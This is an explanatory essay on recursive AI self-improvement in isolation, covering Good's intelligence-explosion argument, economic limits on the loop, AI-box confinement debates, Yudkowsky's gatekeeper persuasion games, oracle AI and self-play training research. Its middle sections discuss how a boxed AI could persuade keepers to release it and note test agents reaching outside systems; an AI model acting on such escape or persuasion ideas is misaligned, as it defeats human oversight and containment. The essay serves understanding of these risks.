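# Recursive self-improvement by AI in an isolated environment, and why it has not yet produced rapid gains

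## The self-improvement loop and what isolation cuts off

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better version of itself, or a better successor, which then does the same. In a well-known thought experiment, such a system runs in an isolated environment (a "box"), with little or no exchange with the outside world, and quickly improves itself without help until it far exceeds human ability. AI systems now write much of the software that goes into their successors, so why have they not improved as rapidly as the system in the thought experiment?

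Each round of self-improvement depends on chips, fresh data, a reliable judge of what counts as better, and people who choose which problems deserve the effort, none of which a sealed computer can replenish. No developer has publicly reported leaving a frontier system (one of the most capable of its time) to improve itself in full isolation, so the thought experiment has never been tested directly. Inside AI companies, which can buy or hire most of these things, AI does speed up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that this feedback is too weak for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

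### Good's argument and the seed AI

The British mathematician Irving John Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument the form in which people still quote it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile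 enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

By Good's definition, the first machine is better than people at everything, including designing machines. But the machine it designs may not improve on it by as much as it improved on people, and Good's three steps leave out the chips, data and time that each new design would take. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premise explicit, in a passage that the economist Tom Cunningham reproduces in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong under the models of Cunningham and colleagues, because machines could keep designing better machines without an explosion if ideas become harder to find as research advances, or if one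 scarce input holds back all the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the term "seed AI" in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He called the growth of human culture weakly self-improving, because a roughly constant improver, the human brain, works on a stock of knowledge in which each item makes the next easier to acquire. In a strongly self-improving process, additions to the stock also make the improver more intelligent. He thought the history of culture sets no lower limit on the speed of a strongly self-improving process at the beginning, because it starts with a very weak improver, and no upper limit on its speed later.

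In his early stages, human programmers dominate, and the AI works on small parts of itself against clear-cut measures that the programmers supply. In a later stage, the AI does a significant portion of the work, but overall progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. Parts of this still hold. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persist in choosing goals.

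### Three meanings of one term

"Recursive self-improvement" has since come to mean at least three different things. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, have grouped some prominent users of the term by meaning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use it for any feedback from AI to AI research. Anthropic reserves it for full automation, a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that it has not reached that point. The third group uses it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth.

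METR's example of the third group is the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who sets three conditions for the loop in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. The loop has to be closed, with models producing further models, each model has to yield bigger improvements than the one before, and the loop has to keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects friction to keep all three conditions from being met, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

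One of these claims can be true when another is false, so it matters which one a speaker means. Cunningham and colleagues point out that, by the loosest standard, almost any technology in history has improved itself. A fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each discovery took more effort than the last. Progress could also accelerate in a laboratory full of people, as long as AI kept making them more productive. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who now separates a "maximalist" version of self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI laboratories compounds.

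Recursive self-improvement here has a broad meaning, close to Ord's in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It includes gains that build on themselves and gains that die out, whether people still do almost all the work or none of it. Two other terms describe stronger claims. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by self-improvement; in some mathematical models, capability becomes infinite in finite time.

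### One turn of the loop

Suppose a system runs on a fixed set of chips with fixed data, and nobody outside sends it anything or answers its questions. How much of the self-improvement loop could it complete?

Each turn of the loop begins with a proposal to change the training method, the data, the model's internal design or the software around it. Proposals require ideas and some sense of which ones are worth trying. The sealed system would have only the knowledge it retained from training and the results of its own experiments, with no new papers or colleagues. Running more copies of itself would only partly make up for the missing colleagues because, according to Interconnects, agents built on similar models sample from the same distribution of solutions. Anthropic also places humans' remaining advantage at this stage, in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising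 dead ends.

The next step is to turn the proposal into working code, and isolation hinders this step the least. To carry out a project rather than answer a single prompt, a language model needs an agent scaffold, the program that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working on a task. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe that anyone can inspect and edit a scaffold, including the agent itself. They regard such editing as the most concrete form of an AI rewriting itself. All of this can happen in an isolated environment, but it requires inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, and the number of chips limits how many agents can work at the same time.

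The next step is to test research ideas, which takes compute. AI companies often devote a large part of their chips to these experiments. A sealed system could run experiments too, but it would have fewer chips left to run its own agents or train its successor. More intelligence may be a poor substitute for computing time. If it takes a week of training to find out whether an idea works, a smarter researcher may choose better ideas to test but still have to wait a week for the result.

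The result then has to be checked by a verifier, which is anything that can tell whether an answer or a change is correct or better, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. (Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for checkers whose verdict carries a guarantee and call the others judges; here it covers both.) Some verifiers would work as well in isolation as outside it. For example, tests can check a program and a clock can time it. Much of what people want from a better model can't be checked this way. Lambert points to a long-standing gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that users find more productive. An isolated system has no users, so it would have to rely on its own opinion or on measures installed before it was sealed off. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where formal verifiers supply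 the signal and weakest where a model assesses itself.

If the change passes, the system trains a successor. The stock of chips again limits this step, which uses training compute, the computing power spent on training the final model. Better methods loosen the limit by getting more out of the same chips. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raised efficiency 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, judged by the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its basic measure of text prediction. It is less clear whether the successor also needs new data. Some economists expect a shortage of high-quality data to hold capabilities back, while others argue that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of existing data,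 in which case a fixed store would matter less.

A sealed system would lack a good deal, but it could still improve by using its compute more efficiently. Ord writes the amount of AI labour available for research as L = C × A, where C is the compute devoted to the research and A is the efficiency with which the AI uses it. If A doubles while C stays fixed, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. The economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Cunningham quotes, describe a "software-only singularity" in which virtual researchers on a fixed stock of compute improve their own algorithms, which frees compute for more virtual researchers, who make further improvements. This is the most serious case for rapid growth in isolation, but it depends on efficiency gains arriving faster than they become harder to find, and on experiments that do not need ever more chips.

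Economists measure how much a missing input matters with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If, for illustration, 1% more experimental compute brings 0.4% more algorithmic improvements a month, the elasticity is 0.4. If it stays at that value, doubling experimental compute brings about 32% more improvements, since 2 to the power 0.4 is roughly 1.32. But the elasticity may well change. When two inputs are strong complements (more of one is of little use without more of the other), the scarce one increasingly limits progress, and a loop that sped up at first can stall. Multiplying the elasticities along the loop gives a measure of its overall strength.

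### Three degrees of isolation

A system can be isolated to very different degrees, and people often apply evidence from one setting to claims about another. It helps to distinguish between a fully sealed system, a sandboxed experiment in which people set up a restricted environment and score the results, and an AI company.

| | Fully sealed system | Sandboxed experiment | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
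| Chips | The same from start to finish | As many as the experimenters allow | The company keeps buying more |
| Data | What is in store, plus what the system generates | What the experimenters provide, plus what the system generates | The company keeps buying, collecting and generating more |
| Judge | Only verifiers already inside | A score that people chose, with people checking the outcome | Tests, staff and customers |
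| Staff | None | The experimenters | The company keeps hiring |
| Public cases | None known | Many, mostly small | Several, mainly through the companies' own reports |

One of Anthropic's regular tests of new models is an example of the middle column. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude does all the work in this small research loop, but people chose the goal and the measure of success before it began.

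Nearly all the published research follows this pattern. Chen and colleagues sorted their 1,250 papers partly by who validates the improvement. In almost all of them, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. Loops without human review are sparse in every category of the survey, and even these would not count as sealed if people had picked the starting model, supplied the chips and measured the result. The combination closest to the thought experiment is a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" with nobody checking, and the survey identifies it as the most consequential. However, the survey is a sample weighted towards recent papers, and it covers the leading companies' practice only through what they publish, so it would miss an unpublished experiment in full isolation.

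AI companies are the least isolated of all. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as economic feedback loops, separate from the loop in which AI improves algorithms, and consider it self-evident that they already operate within individual firms. Isolation would cut off all of these economic loops. A company's rate of progress therefore overstates what its models could do alone, because some of that progress comes from the chips and data it buys. Reliance on human review has the opposite effect, since it can slow a company down. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. An isolated system would avoid that delay, but would have no human reviewers to catch its mistakes.

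## The AI in a box thought experiment

In the usual version of the thought experiment, the box protects people from the machine, and it is also where the machine, without outside help, becomes far more intelligent than they are. These two ideas have separate histories. Writers on safety asked whether people could keep a far more intelligent system confined and still use its answers, while writers on growth asked whether a small, isolated project could outgrow the rest of the world. Someone could accept one idea and reject the other, because whether a box could hold a superintelligence is a separate question from whether one could develop inside it.

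### The case against confinement

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called confining a superhuman intelligence "intrinsically impractical". He was replying to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming and posed a threat, but he thought people could examine its results and use them safely if they confined it physically or built rules into it. Vinge asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in a house with limited access to data, by captors who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner would live through a year in about 32 seconds of the captors' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get free after some years of the prisoner's own time.

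He was almost as sceptical of rules. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a system clearly less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Competition also weakens physical confinement, because whoever loosens it gets more use out of the system.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examines the idea more systematically and distinguishes three levels of AI. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He suggests creating the early systems in a simulated world and studying them there before giving them any access to the real one. In the ideal case, which he calls the "leakproof singularity", nothing gets out of the simulated world. In principle, AI+ systems inside it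 could create better systems over many cycles, until one of them was AI++.

Chalmers calls this ideal "impossible, or at least pointless". A system that has no effect on people is of no use or interest to them. They must at least observe it, and then information has left the box and affected them. He adds that a leakproof box would also have to keep out information about people, because an AI++ that understood its keepers well enough could bring about its own release even if nobody spoke to it. Today's language models fail that condition before they are used, because they learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote.

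Set out premise by premise, the case against the box goes roughly like this:

1. There is a system in the box that is far more intelligent than the people outside.
2. Those people want something from it, so they at least observe it.
3. What they observe affects what they do, and they are able to open the box.
4. A system that much more intelligent than its keepers can get them to open it.
5. The system has goals that it would serve better outside.

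Therefore the box will not hold.

Each further restriction on what a boxed AI can let out removes some of its benefit to people, and blocking all output removes all of it. Boxes can still be useful. Chalmers thinks that confining an AI++ may be hopeless, but that the prospects are better with early AI and AI+, and that even an imperfect virtual world is almost certainly safer than giving such a system a body. The argument against boxes is strongest when the system is far more intelligent than the people confining it, and it weakens as that gap narrows. But a smaller gap does not guarantee containment, since in 2026 AI agents under test at several laboratories reached outside systems even though they were far less capable than an AI++.

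### Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments

Many people doubt that a machine could talk them into opening the box. They think they could always say no. In 2002 Yudkowsky began offering these doubters a bet. He would play the AI, the doubter would play the "gatekeeper", and they would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay.

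For the first two games, the players agreed in advance only on the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote the fuller rules afterwards and says he had kept to his side of them all along. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper anything in the real world, such as money. The gatekeeper must choose voluntarily to release the AI, so tricking them into typing the words of release by accident doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way, including bad logic, flat refusal or stepping out of character. The gatekeeper also has the final say in any dispute over the rules. Neither player may ever reveal more than the outcome unless both consent.

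Yudkowsky played the first game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, for $10, and the second in July against David McFadzean, for $20. Both let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three more games. Yudkowsky had put up the money in the first two, but now strangers were offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he checked that they could afford to lose it. He won the first of these games and lost the next two, for a total of three releases in five games. He then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. His only explanation of how he won is that there was no especially clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

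Yudkowsky set out to attack the claim that a person who has resolved to say no will go on saying it. One release is enough to refute a claim that sweeping. Russell and McFadzean both let the AI out, although they had been sure they would not and McFadzean knew how the first game had ended.

Estimating a success rate from five games is much harder. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of some population, three successes in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because for the early games Yudkowsky wanted people who recommended boxing as a safety plan and said they could not imagine losing. The later players struck him as merely curious, and they had far more money at stake, so nobody can tell whether he lost to them because of the money, their attitude or chance.

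Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that onlookers could not read them and claim the argument would never have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers let the AI out. The winning argument might have depended on the fiction of the game, or on something these gatekeepers already believed about AI. When Yudkowsky announced the protocol, Michael Wiik objected on the same mailing list that he could not see what it would prove, since the person playing the AI might lie. Yudkowsky (2002) replied that the gatekeeper is the one who has to announce publicly that the AI got out. That is a fair answer about the outcome, but it does not explain why the gatekeeper gave in. Years later, a commenter on *About the AI Box Experiment* still complained that too much of the test depended on Yudkowsky's assurances.

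A real gatekeeper would have to resist a superintelligence for years, rather than a human player for an afternoon, which suggests that the real job would be harder. But a real gatekeeper would also have far stronger reasons to refuse, because giving in during the game leads only to the loss of a few dollars and fictional harm. Five unpublished conversations can't show which of these differences matters more. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

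### Oracles

If people need to get something out of a boxed AI, they might restrict its output to answers. The standard treatment of this idea is *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), which defines an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper analyses and criticises various ways of controlling an oracle AI, and finds considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design. It concludes that an oracle AI may be safer than an unrestricted one, but could still be dangerous.

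Most of the danger comes from the oracle's goals. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) summarises the argument that if these goals conflict with those of its users, isolating the oracle gives them little assurance of safety. The paper adds a problem that would remain even if the oracle were perfectly honest. Some predictions change what they predict, so giving an answer can amount to taking an action. For example, if an oracle forecasts a bank run and its users believe it, the forecast may cause the run.

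Yudkowsky had made a related objection in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He asked whether the oracle thinks about the consequences of answering, and whether it cares about them as the person asking does, and so would warn them of harm. Either possibility creates a problem for the designer, because an oracle that cares how the world turns out has a reason to shape its answers, while one that doesn't care will answer dangerous questions as readily as harmless ones.

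There are two decent replies. One is to build a system with no goals, which challenges the fifth premise above without relying on stronger containment. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* cites a recent proposal of this kind by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Their "Scientist AI" would consist of a model of the world that generates theories to explain data and a machine that answers questions from those theories. The other reply is that an oracle should be compared with what people would otherwise build. In an early mailing-list discussion of "passive AI", Bostrom argued that a wise user could ask questions that would make the later steps safer. An unwise user might ask dangerous questions, but without an oracle would presumably build an unsafe AI that acts on the world directly. He thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions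 first than to persuade them to build a friendly world-transforming AI.

Chalmers doubts that such systems would be a lasting solution, because he expects people to build autonomous ones sooner or later, if only by emulating brains. He also notes that systems without autonomy would be limited, and that any intelligence explosion involving them would be limited to the same extent. If he is right, an oracle's lack of autonomy makes it safer but also makes it a poor candidate for runaway growth.

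### Where self-improvement enters

All these arguments assume that a superintelligence is already in the box. They don't need to explain how it got there, because they are about whether the box would hold. Yudkowsky's rules make this assumption explicit. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the person playing the AI can reply "here's a cure", and within the game the cure works. If the gatekeeper wants to inspect the source code, the AI player decides what the gatekeeper finds, because the AI is assumed to be advanced enough to rewrite it. These rules are reasonable for a test of persuasion, but they mean that the game begins after all the AI's growth in capability has taken place.

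The thought experiment usually relies on Good's argument about machines that design better machines. In Chalmers's version, there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He considers these figures cautious and thinks "within years" is a reasonable guess for the later steps. Each step carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention.

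A box could well be a defeater. It deliberately restricts what a system can access, so a system that knows how to design a better successor may lack the means to build it. Chalmers notes in a footnote that limited resources are a borderline case, because they could count either as circumstances that stop a system from using a capacity or as a reason to say it never had the capacity. Either way, an argument for an intelligence explosion "absent defeaters" doesn't apply to a system in a box unless someone can show that the box leaves it everything it needs.

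Chalmers points out that a system in a virtual world can be no faster and no larger than the underlying computer allows, which limits how far it could amplify itself. A detailed simulation of a physical world would also take an enormous amount of computing power. A simple world, with its inhabitants' minds run as separate programs, would need less. But the inhabitants would then have trouble improving themselves, because they could search their whole world, including their own bodies, without finding the programs that do their thinking. Their makers would have to give them special access to those programs.

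Chalmers concludes that an intelligence explosion within a virtual world may be limited, at least while people's own computing power is limited. He adds that this may not be a bad thing, since people could examine early systems without worrying about an explosion. This is consistent with his warning that an AI++ would almost certainly get out, but together the two claims suggest that such a system would be unlikely to develop inside the virtual world. It would have to be superintelligent when it was put there, or someone outside would have to keep supplying it with computing power.

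Speed raises the same difficulty. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an argument he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. The argument assumes that computer speed doubles every two years and that AI systems as able as people take over the work of designing processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop the process at some point. In a sealed box it would stop before the first doubling, because nobody would manufacture the faster processors that the AI systems designed. They could still write faster software for the processors they have, but they could speed up only as much as software alone allowed.

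It is unclear how much speed alone would achieve, a doubt Vinge raised about his own example. He called a mind that merely thinks faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. The prisoner in his house already has a human mind and presumably an education, but for a system alone in a box, the rewiring is the hard part.

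### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a small project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson pointed out that farming and then industry had each made the human economy grow many times faster than before, and he thought another such change could have it doubling in weeks or months. But he expected the growth to spread across many firms and countries that trade with each other and copy one another's advances, whereas Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from obscurity to dominance before anyone else could respond.

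Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations and that no single group produces more than a small fraction of them. An isolated project would therefore have to match the combined output of all the groups that share their work. He also expected a capable AI to need a vast stock of knowledge more than a few deep insights into how minds work. To test the idea of a self-improving project, he imagined a company that makes tools for making better tools and keeps the best ones for its own use. The engineer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s, when he set out to build computer tools that would make his team better at building computer tools. His group produced the mouse and much of what later became personal computing, but the rest of the world adopted its ideas and was not left behind.

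Yudkowsky's best reply was that all of Hanson's cases were only weakly self-improving. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't make them more intelligent, so, he argued, the history of firms and economies was the wrong evidence for how fast a strongly self-improving system could improve. Hanson's best answer was that theories about an unprecedented process have no record of success, and he preferred to rely on ideas that had already worked in other cases.

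Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could settle the matter in 2008, but later events favour Hanson on where AI developers get their inputs. The companies behind the leading language models buy chips from a worldwide industry, train on text by millions of authors and read their rivals' papers. Hanson's view of the method has held up less well. In the debate he supported Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Language models have picked up far more of this knowledge through general learning algorithms, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. No system has yet improved itself in the strong sense that Yudkowsky meant, so his central claim remains untested.

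Hanson objects that a secretive team in a basement would fall behind a world that shares its innovations. His objection applies with more force to a sealed system, which cannot even read about those innovations. The basement team can keep its own discoveries private and still use everyone else's, and it can order more hardware and hire another engineer.

### Byrnes and the basement

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on AI safety, defends a version of the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario that does not depend on a small team out-producing the world. In the scenario, which he describes as typical a decade or two ago, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent through recursive self-improvement, in days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little computing power. "Foom" is slang for such a sudden rise in capability. Byrnes acknowledges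 that most AI safety researchers now regard this scenario as something between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified", but he still expects something much closer to it than they do.

Byrnes disagrees with these researchers mostly about algorithms. They expect language models to lead to superintelligence, while he expects it to come from a different kind of AI, more like the brain, that is far more powerful and uses computing power far more efficiently. He expects this AI to appear suddenly, in one place, in a world that is not ready for it. If such an algorithm exists, Hanson's point about inputs is much weaker, because whoever discovers the algorithm could use a small fraction of the chips that companies use today. In 2010, Chalmers also believed that software was the main obstacle to AI and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Byrnes, in effect, thinks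 this is still true. He discusses the same "qualitatively different" next generation of AI in a later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*.

An obvious objection is that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now, given how much money it would make. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very valuable technologies seldom go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he gives two exceptions: wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat, whose new shape caught on in 2025. These examples show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time. They are weaker support for the rest of his scenario, in which an enormous improvement puts a single team far ahead, because a wheeled suitcase is a modest improvement that any manufacturer can copy once it is on sale.

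Other critics doubt that such a large improvement remains to be found. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, a more brain-like algorithm might improve on language models without far surpassing them. Another respondent expects a slower transition, of perhaps six months to a few years, with some chance that it takes a decade. This critic's view does not depend on language models reaching superintelligence, so it could hold even if Byrnes is right about their limits.

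Byrnes's strongest point is that the record of language models is weak evidence of how an unknown algorithm would behave. Language models need huge data centres, but another algorithm might not, and the human brain is some evidence that general intelligence can run on much less. The same uncertainty also weakens his position, because nobody can examine an algorithm that nobody has found. The slow and costly progress of language models does not refute him, but it gives no reason to expect the leap either.

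In his account, too, much of the sudden gain could come from the discovery itself. A team that found a far more efficient algorithm would see capability rise sharply even if the system never modified its own code, and self-improvement would add to that. The algorithm would still need something to learn from. The brains that Byrnes takes as his model learn over many years from other people and from an environment that responds to their actions, and a computer isolated in a basement would have neither.

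## Learning without new data from outside

An isolated system could learn only from the data it already had and the data it generated. For some tasks, a program given only the rules can become better than any person by practising against itself, provided that the computer can check which attempts succeeded. Language models have gained less from training on their own output, and the gains depend heavily on how well that output is marked.

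### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no examples of human play. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the game's result. Before moving, the program searches ahead, using the network to decide which lines of play to follow, and this search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, which is scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then brings the network's first guesses closer to the moves found by the search, and its estimates closer to the actual results.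 The improved network then guides the next search.

AlphaZero started from random moves and overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours. It overtook the leading shogi program, Elmo, in less than two hours and an early version of DeepMind's Go program in eight. In a 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games, though it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered on its own the twelve chess openings that humans play most often. Training this quickly took a great deal of hardware, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games and another 64 training the network.

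AlphaZero improved rapidly by playing against itself, without new data from outside. The rules determine the result of every finished game without error and take very little computation to apply. The opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner, so the games never become too easy or hopelessly hard. But the gains were narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero also did not improve its own learning method, which its designers had fixed in advance.

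### Training on verified samples

Language models can learn in a similar way. The model writes many answers to a problem, a verifier throws out the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. This can work even if the model usually fails. If it solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance that 50 attempts include at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Training on the correct answers can then teach the model to solve the problem regularly. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew 10,000 samples for each problem, found many mathematics problems that a model could solve only rarely.

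The difficulty is in picking out the correct answers. Suppose the verifier passes every correct answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. The verifier accepts all 50 correct answers and about 48 of the wrong ones, so only about 51% of the accepted answers are correct. In general, if s is the model's success rate and f is the share of wrong answers that get through, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

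s / (s + (1 − s) × f).

On a harder problem with a 1% success rate, the same verifier would produce a training set with only about 17% correct answers. A model therefore needs the most accurate verifier for the problems it has most to learn from.

Whether a second round would help depends on why the verifier accepted wrong answers. If its mistakes are random, and the model learns to reproduce the mixture of answers it was trained on, about 95% of the answers accepted in the second round will be correct. But software tests do not make mistakes at random, because a faulty program that passes them once will pass them every time. After the first round, all the model's remaining wrong answers would be of the kind that the tests accept, so the tests would remove nothing and accuracy would stay at 51% however often the process was repeated.

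Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a limit of this kind when a model keeps trying until an answer passes a check. More attempts do not make a false pass less likely, so accuracy has a ceiling that more computing power cannot raise. On two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, weaker models also had more false passes. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Proof checkers are much more thorough than software tests, which is one reason mathematics suits this kind of training so well.

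### When the model marks its own work

Without a test suite or proof checker, an isolated model would have to judge its own answers. It could still learn something if it were better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation–verification gap. They measure it as the increase in average quality when a model filters its own answers. For example, if a model gets 30% of its answers right, and 40% of the answers it approves are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. One round of training on the approved answers can add roughly that much, give or take any error in the training.

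Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each mathematics problem from a range of open models and had the same model judge each answer. The smallest models had no gap under almost any method of judging, so selecting answers by their own judgments did not help, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, with a suitable method of judging, the gap grew with training compute when measured as a share of the improvement still possible. This might seem to favour runaway growth, because a better model can also improve itself more.

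But when they repeated the process, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's size, and the answers became less varied. This makes sense, because a model that has learned to write only what it approves of can no longer learn from its own approval. An older forum post, *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, predicted this with 65% confidence, before its author knew of any measurements. Song and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. Today's models probably start with larger gaps on hard problems, but that alone would not stop the gaps from closing.

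### Problems that the model sets itself

A sealed system also needs a supply of suitable problems. AlphaZero got these by playing against itself, so every improvement in the player made the next game harder. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model set its own programming problems and then solved them. It had to work out the output from a program and its input, find an input that would give a certain output, or write a program that fit a set of examples. Running the code in Python provided the correct answer.

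The model earns a reward for setting problems of the right difficulty. If it solves a problem every time or never, the reward for setting it is zero. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so setting a problem that it solves in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875. This is meant to keep practice just within the model's reach, as self-play does in chess.

After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points better than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had chosen. Although the training used only code, the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points and its programming score by only 5.0. A larger version gained more, and a smaller one gained less. The smaller one also seemed to stop improving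 on the kind of problems it had practised.

"Zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this last stage of training. Zhao and colleagues began with a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, whereas AlphaZero began with random weights. The large gain in mathematics may mean that the practice mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

Later systems show how hard it is to keep such a loop going. R-Zero splits the work between a "challenger" and a "solver". It does not use Python, and instead treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This extends the method to problems no program can check, but any mistake the solver makes consistently will also count as correct. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which self-play usually collapsed unless researchers controlled what entered the training set and tied the reward to something real.

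In practice, the challenger often goes wrong first. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a common pattern in which models improve quickly at first, then become unstable after a few rounds as the challenger drifts towards trivial or impossible problems. According to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the problems stop changing in substance at about the time the solver stops improving, but their wording still varies enough that standard measures don't detect this. *SQL-Zero* (2026) applied self-play to turning questions into database queries. Its 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.4% accuracy after one round, 58.0% after two and 58.4% after three. A smaller model improved in the second round and got worse in the third. Each sequence comes from a single run, which isn't enough to identify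 the cause of these changes.

The best evidence against an early plateau is *J-Zero* (2026), which kept improving through at least ten rounds while the systems it was compared with got worse after two. It also improved on tasks that have no formal verifier, because it trained a judge alongside the challenger and the solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers that the system ranks by how it produced them, rather than by the judge's own scores. For example, an answer that the solver built up from smaller parts ranks above the answer it gave in one go. This provides a training signal from inside the closed loop, but it assumes that the more careful procedure gives the better answer, which may become less reliable as the solver's first attempts improve. Ten rounds of progress show that a plateau after two or three is not inevitable, but they are still far from growth that speeds itself up.

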